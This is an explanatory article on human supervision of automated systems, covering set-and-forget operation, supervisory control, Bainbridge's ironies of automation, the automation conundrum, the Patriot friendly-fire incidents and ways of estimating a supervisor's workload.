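# Set-and-Forget Automation or Human Supervision: Workload, Attention and Readiness to Take Over

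## Set-and-forget operation, supervisory control and readiness: the basic ideas

Automation means giving a machine or program work that a person did before or could do. Whoever installs an automated system also decides, deliberately or by default, what the people around it will do while it runs. They can leave it alone until it finishes, or one of them can keep watch and be ready to step in. This choice arises with ovens, autopilots, chemical plants, cars that steer themselves and software agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf). It is a topic in human factors, the branch of engineering and psychology concerned with how people work with machines.

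*In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) uses a coffee maker to explain how set-and-forget operation differs from human supervision. The owner fills the reservoir, checks the beans, puts a cup in place, sets the timer and goes to bed. In set-and-forget operation, a person starts the system, and it then runs to completion or to a safe stop with nobody watching. If the coffee maker fails, the owner finds out in the morning and has lost only a cup of coffee.

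Now suppose that the owner has to supervise the machine through the night. The owner will not sleep much, and the machine will need a display that shows its current state. The owner has to learn the order of the states and what could make each change fail, and might want an alarm that rings just before each change as a reminder to check that it goes right. Supervision does not improve the coffee, but it creates a job that requires equipment and training the unattended machine did not need.

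The night watch is an example of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors an automated system and intervenes when necessary, while the system handles moment-to-moment control. The supervisor is whoever is assigned to monitor and intervene, whether the employer calls that person an operator, safety driver, remote assistant or controller.

Engineers describe the same positions in terms of the control loop, the cycle of sensing a state, comparing it with a target, acting and sensing again. A person in the loop controls the system directly, like the driver of a manual car in rush-hour traffic. A person on the loop supervises and can intervene. A person out of the loop neither controls the system nor follows what it does. Barshi, who studies pilots and air traffic controllers at NASA, thinks being on the loop is by far the hardest position to maintain. It is easy to stay in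 the loop for people who know how to work the machine, and to stay out of it for people who don't need to care about the machine, but people on the loop have little to do and must still be able to step in. Some Tesla drivers, he notes, have slept at the wheel while using cruise control and lane-centring, so they were out of the loop in a car designed for a driver on the loop.

Researchers have used these phrases loosely. In *The Out-of-the-Loop concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2019) found no consensus on what "out of the loop" meant or how to measure it. They proposed definitions based on whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and how far the driver monitors the situation. An observer can see physical control, but monitoring is harder to judge because a driver who is looking at the road may be thinking about something else.

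### Where supervisory control came from

Supervisory control grew out of remote handling. Technicians first moved radioactive material with mechanical linkages while looking through leaded glass, and later with powered arms that fed forces back to the hand. In the late 1950s planners began to think about doing such work on the moon. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to go there and back, and an operator who steers an arm using a delayed picture tends to overcorrect, which makes the arm swing back and forth. The remedy was to put a computer at the far end, where it could run the feedback loop and react at once to hazards while the person on Earth sent instructions and watched the results.

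Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed this scheme through the 1960s and 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) applied it to undersea work, reviewing how people control remote vehicles, especially their arms and sensors, at different degrees of automation. Divers were then close to the greatest depth at which they could work without serious risk. Some undersea jobs were always the same and suited a fixed program, but many differed each time, and no robot of the day could do those alone. So the person did the planning, and the computer controlled the vehicle between the person's decisions.

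Sheridan's supervisor has five jobs: to plan the work, instruct the computer, monitor what it does, intervene when it goes wrong, and learn from the run to plan better next time. A manipulator system that T. L. Brooks built at MIT in the late 1970s illustrates all five. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator first worked out the sequence, then entered it by pushing buttons: grip the nut, turn it half a turn, pull. If the resistance to the pull exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, so the manipulator let go, went back and turned it again. The operator pressed another button to run the sequence and watched. To intervene, the operator pulled on the control stick or pressed "stop". After a trial run, the operator could correct the sequence and store it.

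When the operator intervened, the control arm in their hand and the working arm on the job were in different positions, and the system had to correct the mismatch before manual work could continue. This is a mechanical example of a takeover, in which control passes from the system to the person. A human supervisor's understanding of the process can similarly fail to match its actual state.

Sheridan and Verplank also set out a scale of ten levels of automation, which later authors have revised. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) gives a version in which the computer offers no help at level 1 and suggests a single action at level 4. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, at level 6 it allows a set time for a veto before acting, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The scale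 measures the machine's share in a decision but not whether anyone is watching, so a level 7 system can report its actions when nobody is there to read the reports.

A single number also hides which part of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore separated four functions that a designer can automate, each to a different degree:

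- acquiring information, as when a radar turns by itself to stay on a target;
- analysing information, as when a display projects a plant's output from past readings;
- deciding, as when a warning system recommends a manoeuvre to keep an aircraft clear of the ground;
- acting, as when a photocopier sorts and staples the copies.

The division matters because, as Parasuraman and his co-authors stress, automation changes people's work rather than just reducing it. A pilot who receives a recommendation still has to choose. If the system also makes the choice and carries it out, the pilot's remaining work is to check what it does.

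For road vehicles, SAE International, an engineering standards body, sets out the person's duty at each level of automation in its 2021 chart. At Levels 0 to 2, the person in the driver's seat must supervise constantly, and at Level 3 they must drive when the system requests it. At Levels 4 and 5, the system will not require anyone to take over.

### Workload, awareness, vigilance and readiness

Mental workload is the demand a task makes on a person relative to their available mental capacity. Automation can raise or lower it. Hornbæk and his co-authors give the example of a display that reduces a pilot's effort by predicting the aircraft's path, and contrast it with systems so awkward to start or understand that they add work. Demand can also fall so low that attention and performance suffer, which is called underload.

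Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Airliners have a display, the flight mode annunciator, meant to support it by showing which mode the automation is in, but it does not always succeed. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed far off its route. Barshi says this was likely due in part to the pilots' failure to recognise that the autopilot had remained in "heading" mode, which holds a compass direction, and had not switched to "navigation" mode, which follows the planned route. If so, the crew had the controls, the training and several hours in which to act, but did not know they needed to.

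Vigilance is the ability to sustain attention over time, and the vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's detection of rare signals the longer they keep watch. Complacency is when a supervisor checks the system less than its risk of failure warrants, usually because it has worked correctly for so long. Complacency and the vigilance decrement are separate problems, but they often occur together.

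Readiness depends on all of these. A person who is not in control is "at the ready" if they could take over correctly within the time a failure allows. This time budget runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment at which intervention can still prevent harm. Readiness therefore varies with the failure, and the same supervisor may be ready for a fault that takes ten minutes to become dangerous but not for one that takes ten seconds. It also requires skill, so an alert person who has forgotten how to fly the aircraft is not ready.

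"At the ready" describes a state, but it is not an established construct with an agreed measure, whereas workload and situation awareness more or less are. The closest technical terms are "on the loop" and, in the driving standards, the "fallback-ready user" of Level 3. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's guide to the SAE levels, this user must be receptive to a request to intervene and respond by taking over the driving in good time. Being receptive is less demanding than monitoring because the user need not watch the road, provided that the request reaches them.

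However, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines a "role" as what the design expects of a person, regardless of what that person actually does. A driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, and a fallback-ready user who has dozed off presumably still holds that role. The role is a duty to be ready, and holding it does not mean that a person is ready.

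### Bainbridge's argument

The classic reason for doubting that human supervisors will be ready to take over comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist then at University College London. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect.

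She begins with the designer, who may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove the operator from the system. The designer automates as much as possible, leaving the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. The designer may have given little thought to supporting the operator in these tasks. They fall into two groups: checking that the automatic system works correctly, and either calling someone more experienced or taking over when it does not.

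Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's watch-keeping experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. An alarm must therefore do the basic monitoring, and someone then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring a written log is the usual way to enforce attention, but it does not help much because people can copy down readings without taking them in. Good automation can also hide a fault by correcting for a drift until it no longer can.

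A deeper problem with checking is that the owner asks the operator to verify the work of a system installed because it does the job better than the operator. The computer may weigh more variables than a person can, and faster, so that the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the owner brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, it is doubtful that the operator's judgement is a reliable check on them.

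Then comes the takeover, for which Bainbridge distinguishes three things that the operator needs and that automation takes away.

The first is manual skill. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new level in a few actions, and the output changes smoothly. An inexperienced operator overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. This skill fades without practice, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. That operator will also find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction a moment earlier. Takeovers usually happen because something is wrong, when the work demands more skill than usual.

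Knowledge of the process fades too, because people readily recall what they use often. They acquire this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. For many present-day supervisors, never having had the skills is a more relevant problem than losing them, because they have never done the job manually.

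The operator most immediately lacks a picture of the plant's current state. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act within a minute of an alarm has no such picture and decides with very little information.

Together, these steps lead to the paper's central paradox, that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. A further irony is that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because operators intervene less often and get less practice as automation improves.

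Bainbridge reports no experiment of her own, and some parts of her argument are better supported than others. The half-hour limit comes from laboratory watch-keeping experiments, which are not enough to show that monitoring in the hope of catching unlikely faults is "humanly impossible", as she puts it. Studies of process operators support her claims about skill. Some of the evidence she cites also favors automation. When Ephrath and Young compared manual control with an autopilot, people did better by hand on a single control loop but better with the autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. She infers that automatic help is best when workload is high, so the problem of monitoring remains when workload is low.

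Still, the argument has lasted. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, concluded that the ironies remained unresolved. Hornbæk and his co-authors extend them to present-day AI, where people who rely on spell checkers or navigation aids may gradually lose the skills that those tools replace. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply the same criticism to their own profession's usual remedies (training, procedures, design and more automation). If they are right, a designer cannot assume that more training or another display will reduce the difficulty.

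Bainbridge's argument applies only where recovery depends on a person, and she identifies cases where it does not. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the system should shut itself down. Such a system has a safe fallback state, a condition it can reach without human help and in which waiting does little harm, such as a vehicle being stopped off the carriageway. If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds and without warning, a person cannot respond in time, so the system needs a reliable automatic response. Where engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the plant. The hard cases fall between these two, as with an aircraft in flight, which cannot simply stop but has some failures that leave time for a person who knows what is going on to respond.

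In those cases a supervisor may be worth the cost. The organization that runs the system must pay for the hours on watch, the simulator sessions and the displays. It also loses the other work the supervisor could have done, including supervising more systems, up to the number one person can supervise acceptably (the fan-out). In return, it may have someone who can deal with a failure that no designer foresaw. A supervisor who is present but not ready costs almost as much and is much less useful. The decision for any given system therefore requires comparing the cost of keeping a person ready with the benefit of that readiness.

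## Deciding whether a system can run unattended

Whether a system needs a supervisor depends more on how it fails than on how it normally runs. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for air-defence commanders, repeats the factors that Parasuraman and his co-authors thought should guide the level of automation for each function: the automation's reliability, the consequences of its failure, and its effects on the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skill. The list leaves out time and whether the system can stop safely by itself. With those added, a designer can ask five questions, ordered so that an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

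Depending on the answers, the system is likely to suit set-and-forget operation, continuous supervision, manual control or request-driven supervision, in which nobody watches the system all the time but it alerts someone when it needs help.

### Five questions about failure

It makes sense to let a system run unattended when the harm from a failure that nobody deals with, multiplied by how often such failures happen, is less than the burden of supervising it. For example, a coffee machine can be left alone if a failure would only waste a cup of coffee. The estimate of harm has to include harm to people who never agreed to the risk.

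If the harm is serious, the designer needs to know how long it takes to become irreversible. A cold store that warms over several hours leaves time to phone someone at home, which favours request-driven supervision or a regular inspection round. If a fault does its damage in a few minutes, someone needs to be following events already. If there is less time than a person needs to take over, which may be many seconds even for an alert driver, the options are automatic protection, manual control if people can do the job acceptably, or not running the system.

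Request-driven supervision also depends on the system recognising its own limits. Some systems can do this, such as a machine tool that senses a jammed part and stops. Others carry on as normal when their model of the situation is wrong. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave*, calls such automation "strong and wrong", a phrase from his work with Sidney Dekker, and traces the problem to Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. A literal-minded machine cannot tell whether its model matches the world, so it can be wrong without detecting a fault or requesting help.

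The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show how little qualified pilots can do about a faulty automated system even when they supervise it continuously. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on a single sensor, so a false reading made it push the nose down during normal flight. If the pilots countered it, it could start again five seconds later. The first crew did not know that MCAS existed, since neither the manuals nor the training named it, and on about 80% of the fleet the alert for disagreeing sensors did not work. The second crew had a recovery procedure that told them to trim the aircraft with a hand wheel, but at that speed the force of the air on the tail was too great. When they switched the electric trim back on, MCAS reactivated.

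Some observers said afterwards that the automation had not failed, because the software did what its designers had specified. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) discusses how the idea of automation failure becomes problematic as the system's boundaries widen. An analyst who draws the boundary around the software counts no failures on either flight, while one who includes the sensor and the crew's displays counts two. Anyone relying on a supplier's failure rate should therefore check where the supplier drew the boundary.

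The next question is whether the system has a safe fallback state. A robotaxi that has pulled off the road can wait for a remote assistant, and a billing program that stops without losing data can wait until Monday. Such a state favours set-and-forget operation if a stop does little harm, and request-driven supervision if someone has to restart the work soon. It helps only with failures that the system detects, since a vehicle will not pull over for a problem it has not detected.

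To detect and correct what the system misses, a person needs evidence that does not come from the faulty part, enough knowledge to interpret it, and controls that can override the automation. If the person has all three and the failure develops over minutes, continuous supervision is worth considering. If any is missing, the designer has to supply it or treat the system as unattended, even if someone is watching it. Manual control is better when failures are serious and silent, there is no safe fallback, and people can do the work acceptably well.

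The same machine may be safe to leave unattended in some conditions but not in others, so each function and setting needs its own assessment. For example, an autopilot that is safe to leave alone for ten minutes in cruise may be unsafe to leave for ten seconds near the ground.

### What more automation does to the chance of a takeover

The answer to the last of the five questions may get worse as the system gets better. Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, calls this the automation conundrum. As a system gains autonomy and becomes more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it know less about the situation and are less likely to be able to take over. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a news report on her paper, gives complacency, excessive trust and boredom as reasons, and all three grow as the automation improves. In her slides, *Situation Awareness and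 the Future of Automation*, Endsley adds changes in the feedback people receive and the difference between processing information actively and passively.

The conundrum combines two changes that can happen separately. A system can take over more of the work, or it can do the same work with fewer errors. The main pooled evidence is about the first change. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues restate the result of their group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. "DOA" is the degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more within one function or takes on a later function in the sequence from gathering information to acting. The "lumberjack effect", named for the way taller trees fall harder, is the idea that a higher degree of automation helps while it works and hurts more when it fails.

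The analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, then measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau. A tau of +1 means the rankings match, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| As the degree of automation rises | Studies | Average tau | Spread of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in normal running | 16 | +0.51 | One study found a decline, three no relation |
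| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | Five found a decline |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Six found less, two more, four no relation |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Five found less, two more, four no relation |

The evidence is strongest for the gain in normal running. The losses after a breakdown and in awareness were statistically significant, though only narrowly for awareness, and the fall in workload was borderline. Most of the experiments used students as participants. The original papers seldom gave effect sizes, so the analysis shows the direction of changes in performance but not their size.

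Six of the experiments compared automation that analyses information with automation that also chooses the action. The trade-off looked much steeper in these, at +0.68 for normal running and −0.90 after a breakdown. Only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is uncertain. Still, it is plausible that people learn more about the situation when they have to choose each action than when they watch a machine choose. If people's ability to take over matters, the analysts advise leaving them some part in choosing and carrying out actions. They found no degree of automation that brings the benefits without any of the drawbacks.

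A study at a nuclear research laboratory found much the same pattern. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) compared four ways of running a simulated chemical plant: by hand, by choosing among actions the computer proposed, by delegating whichever tasks the operator liked, and by monitoring full automation. More automation improved results in normal running, but under faults it worsened both results and operators' awareness of the situation. Manual control was worse in normal running but steadier, and it beat full automation when the automation failed. The researchers had hoped that free delegation would avoid this trade-off. It came close to full automation in normal running, but under faults it did no better than choosing from proposals.

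The main challenge to the lumberjack model comes from *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), which studied expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. The crews used a computerised system for running test procedures, at several degrees of automation. More automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with failures, and it improved their awareness on the researchers' own measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model has little to offer designers of complex systems. In an earlier exchange, they had doubted that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system.

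Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulated failure was in a plant valve, and the computerised procedures kept working. A tool for handling faults would be expected to help as long as it keeps working. They also objected that the study did not measure normal performance, that eight crews per condition may have been too few to show a difference, and that its awareness test covered which readings mattered but not what they were. Operators did rate themselves as more out of the loop with more automation.

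Wickens and his colleagues were defending their own model, but their point about the valve is good. It also narrows what the model covers. Supervisors in real plants deal with broken valves as well as broken automation, and more automation may well help with the valves. In their reply, Wickens and his colleagues leave open how far the effect applies to real work. A designer can conclude that a supervisor's success rate may fall as automation increases, but has to measure that rate on the system in question.

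### An invented example

Suppose a company runs 100 machines for 8,000 hours a year each. A machine fails once every 10,000 hours on average, so 800,000 machine-hours bring about 80 failures a year. The machines handle 90% of these by themselves, which leaves 8. With nobody watching, all 8 end in a loss. A supervisor who catches 60% of them in time prevents an average of 4.8 losses a year, leaving 3.2.

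Supervisors also make mistakes. They stop machines that were working properly or misread a display, and some of those interventions cause a loss that would not otherwise have happened. If *F* is the number of failures, *h* the share the machines handle, *c* the share of the remainder that the supervisor catches, and *m* the number of losses from mistaken interventions, then

losses = *F* × (1 − *h*) × (1 − *c*) + *m*.

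| Share handled by machines | Share of the rest caught | Losses from mistaken interventions | Total losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Nobody watching | 0 | 8.0 |
| 90% | 60% | 0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 30% | 0 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 60% | 2 | 5.2 |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 8.6 |
| 99% | Nobody watching | 0 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 20% | 0 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 20% | 0.5 | 1.14 |

Supervision does more harm than good once *m*, the number of harmful interventions a year, exceeds the number of losses the supervisor prevents. The two are equal at 4.8 a year with a 60% catch rate, and at 2.4 with a 30% catch rate. If the machines handle 99% of failures and the supervisor catches 20% of the rest, the supervisor prevents 0.16 losses a year, so about one harmful intervention every six years cancels the benefit.

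The example also shows that, despite the automation conundrum, better automation can make the whole operation safer even as the supervisor becomes less useful. The supervisor's catch rate falls from 60% to 20% as the machines improve, yet total losses fall from 3.2 to 0.64. Losses would rise only if the catch rate fell faster than the machines improved. If the machines went from handling 90% to handling 95%, for instance, leaving 4 failures, the catch rate would have to drop below 20% for losses to rise.

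The decision also depends on wages. If one person watches ten machines, the company pays for 80,000 hours of watching a year. At an assumed 50 dollars an hour, each loss prevented costs about 830,000 dollars with the original machines and 25 million with the improved ones. Request-driven supervision might be better value. If the machines detect half of the 8 failures they cannot handle, and a person on call resolves 90% of those, 4.4 losses remain. That is more than the 3.2 under continuous supervision, but nobody has to watch the machines continuously.

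The catch rate is the number most open to doubt. Supervisors get the failures the machine could not handle, which are probably harder than average, so a company that tests its supervisors on easy faults will overestimate the rate.

### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

Even a full crew on duty can catch almost none of a system's errors. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system fires only if an operator authorises the shot in semi-automatic mode, and fires unless an operator stops it in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded air, where objects are easier to confuse. When the Army first fielded Patriot, the guidance was not to use automatic mode.

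In the 1991 Gulf War, the Patriot air defense system engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for an operator to handle each step. The Army came out of the war confident and made automatic mode its normal practice. It also shortened training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported that three aircrew died and that the batteries had apparently destroyed nine Iraqi missiles. Two of the eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, an 18% rate that the Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

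The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. Afterwards, commanders kept the launchers on standby to allow a second look, since the system could not fire until someone brought them to ready. Then a false missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no real missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on the F-18.

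The order that was supposed to preserve the choice of whether to fire set off the launch, even though there was a person in the chain and a deliberate safeguard. For decades the rules had required "positive human control" of such systems, but according to Hawley nobody had clearly defined it, and in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console. He regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in effect.

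For the Patriot crews, nearly all of the five questions had unfavorable answers. A mistake could kill within moments, and the system could not detect when it had misclassified something. It had no safe fallback state, because holding fire is safe if the object is a friendly aircraft but possibly fatal if it is a missile. The crews had little independent evidence because, as MIT Technology Review describes, the control station showed them the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. They had also lost some of the skill they needed. In a briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let officers' skills in tracking other aircraft atrophy.

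An Army board found that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this was hindsight. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a system without checking evidence within easy reach from people who follow it despite knowing of evidence against it. Only failing to check resembles complacency, and the paper links that failure to negligence. Even negligence seems a harsh charge against a crew that followed its training in an organization that taught it to trust the system.

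Problems other than supervision also contributed to the Patriot failures. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a greater part in choosing targets. But as SpaceNews reported, it also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine data from different sensors. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines an earlier stage, when the military buys and develops software. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) likewise treats brittleness and opacity as design problems, and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set once a system is fielded. If that is right, buyers should ask the five questions before they sign the contract.

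### Whether to skip the supervised middle

Hawley uses the design writer Donald Norman's phrase "dangerous middle ground" for systems between manual control and full, reliable automation. These systems are not reliable enough to run alone, but they work well enough that the people supervising them stop paying attention. Some people conclude that continuous supervision of a nearly reliable system is the worst choice, and that an owner should keep people in control until the system can run without them.

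The invented figures do not support this claim as it stands. The same machines have 3.2 losses with supervision and 8 with set-and-forget operation. Supervision does worse only when the supervisor seldom catches anything or often intervenes by mistake.

A better version of the argument is about which machines the company would release. Suppose it would not run machines unattended until they handled 99% of failures, but would release machines that handle 90% because a supervisor is there. It then has 3.2 losses a year, compared with 0.8 for the unattended machines it would otherwise have waited for. The choice also depends on the losses during the wait. If people running the machines by hand would lose 2 a year, supervised machines are worse than both manual operation and the later unattended machines, and the company should skip them. If they would lose 20, skipping supervised machines means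 nearly 17 more losses for every year of delay.

One argument for supervision is that the company may have no other way to learn whether its machines are good enough. Machines that handle 99% of failures leave one unhandled failure per million hours. To be about 95% confident that the rate is no higher, the company needs some 3 million hours without an unhandled failure, which takes this fleet almost four years. Laboratory tests are unlikely to reproduce everything that could go wrong in that time. Hawley similarly thinks crews should build trust step by step from experience, separately for each kind of situation. The need for evidence justifies supervision as a trial, with somebody recording each intervention and a date set for deciding what to do next, but not leaving people on watch for years because nobody has looked at the records. If failures do little harm, the company can collect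 the same evidence from unsupervised machines.

The other reply is that a supervisor may be the only safeguard. In a mass missile attack, operators who insisted on approving each shot would be overwhelmed, and an unsupervised battery could fire on any friendly aircraft it misidentified. Hawley accepts a high level of automation there, with crews who have trained on hard cases and expect the system to be wrong sometimes. After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This was dangerous because missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain approval. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came.

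The Army's original guidance had avoided much of this by keeping automatic mode out of ordinary use, so that an operator had to approve any shot at an aircraft. Dividing the work this way is often better than choosing one arrangement for the whole system, because it limits supervised automation to cases where manual control is too slow and unattended operation is too dangerous. An owner should focus its training on those cases.

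## Estimating the supervisor's workload

An owner who decides to keep a supervisor needs to know how much work the job involves and when it comes. Some tasks will be delayed or left undone if there is too much work, and the supervisor may be slow to react to events if there is very little. A designer can make a first estimate from a list of tasks and some arithmetic before anyone builds the system. Measuring how much of a person's mental capacity the work takes up requires people to try it, at least in a simulator.

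### Counting the work in advance

The designer lists everything the supervisor must do, how often each task comes up and how long it takes. These numbers give the utilization, the share of a period during which the supervisor is busy with required tasks. If the tasks come up *n*₁, *n*₂, … times in a period of length *T*, and take *t*₁, *t*₂, … each time, then

utilization = (*n*₁*t*₁ + *n*₂*t*₂ + …) / *T*.

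Suppose one person supervises ten automated packing machines. The figures below are invented.

| Task | Seconds each time | Times in a quiet hour | Times in a fault hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the status display | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Acknowledge a message or alarm | 15 | 6 | 40 |
| Write a log entry | 60 | 2 | 4 |
| Speak to a colleague | 90 | 1 | 6 |
| Diagnose the fault | 900 | 0 | 1 |
| Run the machine by hand | 600 | 0 | 1 |
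| **Busy time** | | **540 seconds (15%)** | **3,120 seconds (87%)** |

A shift with seven quiet hours and one fault hour has an average utilization of 24%, but no single hour has that utilization. A manager who saw only the average would think the supervisor had plenty of time to spare, which is true in the quiet hours but not in the fault hour, when the supervisor is needed most.

Even the figure for the fault hour is an average. Suppose that 25 of the alarms, three of the calls, two scans of the display and five minutes of diagnosis fall in the first ten minutes. That makes 985 seconds of work in 600 seconds, so the supervisor has to delay, rush or skip more than six minutes of it. The period *T* should therefore be no longer than the time budget of the failure the designer is concerned about. If a fault becomes dangerous in ten minutes, the utilization over an hour is little help in judging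 whether the supervisor can deal with it.

The frequencies can come from the fault records of similar systems, and the durations from timing people as they walk through the tasks on a mock-up. Both depend on the conditions. *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Hooey, Kaber and colleagues, 2017) sorts the sources of an operator's workload into the environment, the task, the equipment and the operator. Poor visibility, a bad radio link or an inexperienced operator can each make the same job take longer, so a range represents the workload better than a single figure. If the diagnosis takes 20 minutes rather than 15, the workload in the fault hour rises from 87% to 95%.

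Watching is hard to count in the list of tasks. If the supervisor must look at the display whenever there is nothing else to do, counting this as a task makes utilization 100% in every hour, so the figure can't distinguish busy hours from quiet ones. Leaving it out gives 15% for the quiet hour, although the supervisor may have been concentrating throughout. It is usually better to leave watching out, say so, and measure mental workload separately.

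### Measuring load once people can try the system

The most common measure of workload is probably the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, the effort it took, their frustration and how well they think they did. Researchers average the six ratings or weight them by how much each mattered to the person. The index is inexpensive and does not interrupt the work, but it depends on memory. It also gives only one set of ratings for the whole period, so ten frantic minutes in a quiet hour may hardly affect the result.

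Instantaneous self-ratings deal with that problem by having the supervisor rate their workload as a single number at intervals during the work. These ratings can track a rise in workload, but each prompt interrupts the supervisor, who may ignore it in the worst minute of an emergency.

A secondary task tests for spare capacity more directly. The person does the main job and also responds to, say, an occasional signal on a second screen. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main job is taking up most of their capacity. However, the extra task adds load, and some people will neglect the main job to keep up with it. A secondary task that relies on hearing can also miss visual overload.

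Physiological measures of workload include heart rhythm, electrical activity in the brain and blood flow to the brain. Sensors can record these throughout a session without the person having to answer questions. But fear and movement also raise heart rate, so the recording does not show whether workload caused a change.

These measures can give different results for the same people doing the same job. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, had students work alone through an emergency procedure on a touchscreen simulator. Each student tried two levels of automation. Under "management by consent", the computer acted after the student approved. Under "management by exception", it proceeded by itself in most situations, and the student could step in.

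Overall NASA-TLX scores were 22 out of 100 under management by consent and 25 under management by exception, a difference that could easily be chance. The rating for time pressure rose more clearly, from 19 to 28. The instantaneous ratings also rose for checking the plant (from 1.41 to 1.76) and for carrying out responses (from 1.24 to 1.62), but not for detecting changes. The secondary task instead indicated lower workload under management by exception, since students responded to it about a fifth faster. Perhaps they felt hurried because the computer set the pace, yet had more time because it did more of the work. Whether more automation appeared to add load or free capacity therefore depended on the measure used.

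Schreck and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier experiment in which students ran a similar procedure without automation. The overall score was 31 in that experiment, against 22 with management by consent. The automation may not explain this difference, because the earlier students also worked in crews of three and did the steps in a different order. On a separate questionnaire, they rated the load of listening to speech at 70, compared with 10 for the students who worked alone. Much of the difference in overall score may therefore come from having crewmates to talk to.

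In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues likewise found that more automation did not consistently reduce workload. Their physiological measures showed some effects that the ratings did not. Four researchers worked on both publications, and one of the report's experiments closely resembles the student experiment, so the report should not count as independent confirmation.

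### Where the work goes

Automation can leave a supervisor with as much to do as before because the manual work it removes is only part of the job. Hooey and colleagues write that the supervisor may also have to monitor the automation, manage it, and work out what has happened when it fails or does something surprising. They note that this can be more demanding than controlling the system by hand. Someone also has to coordinate with the people whose work the automation has not changed.

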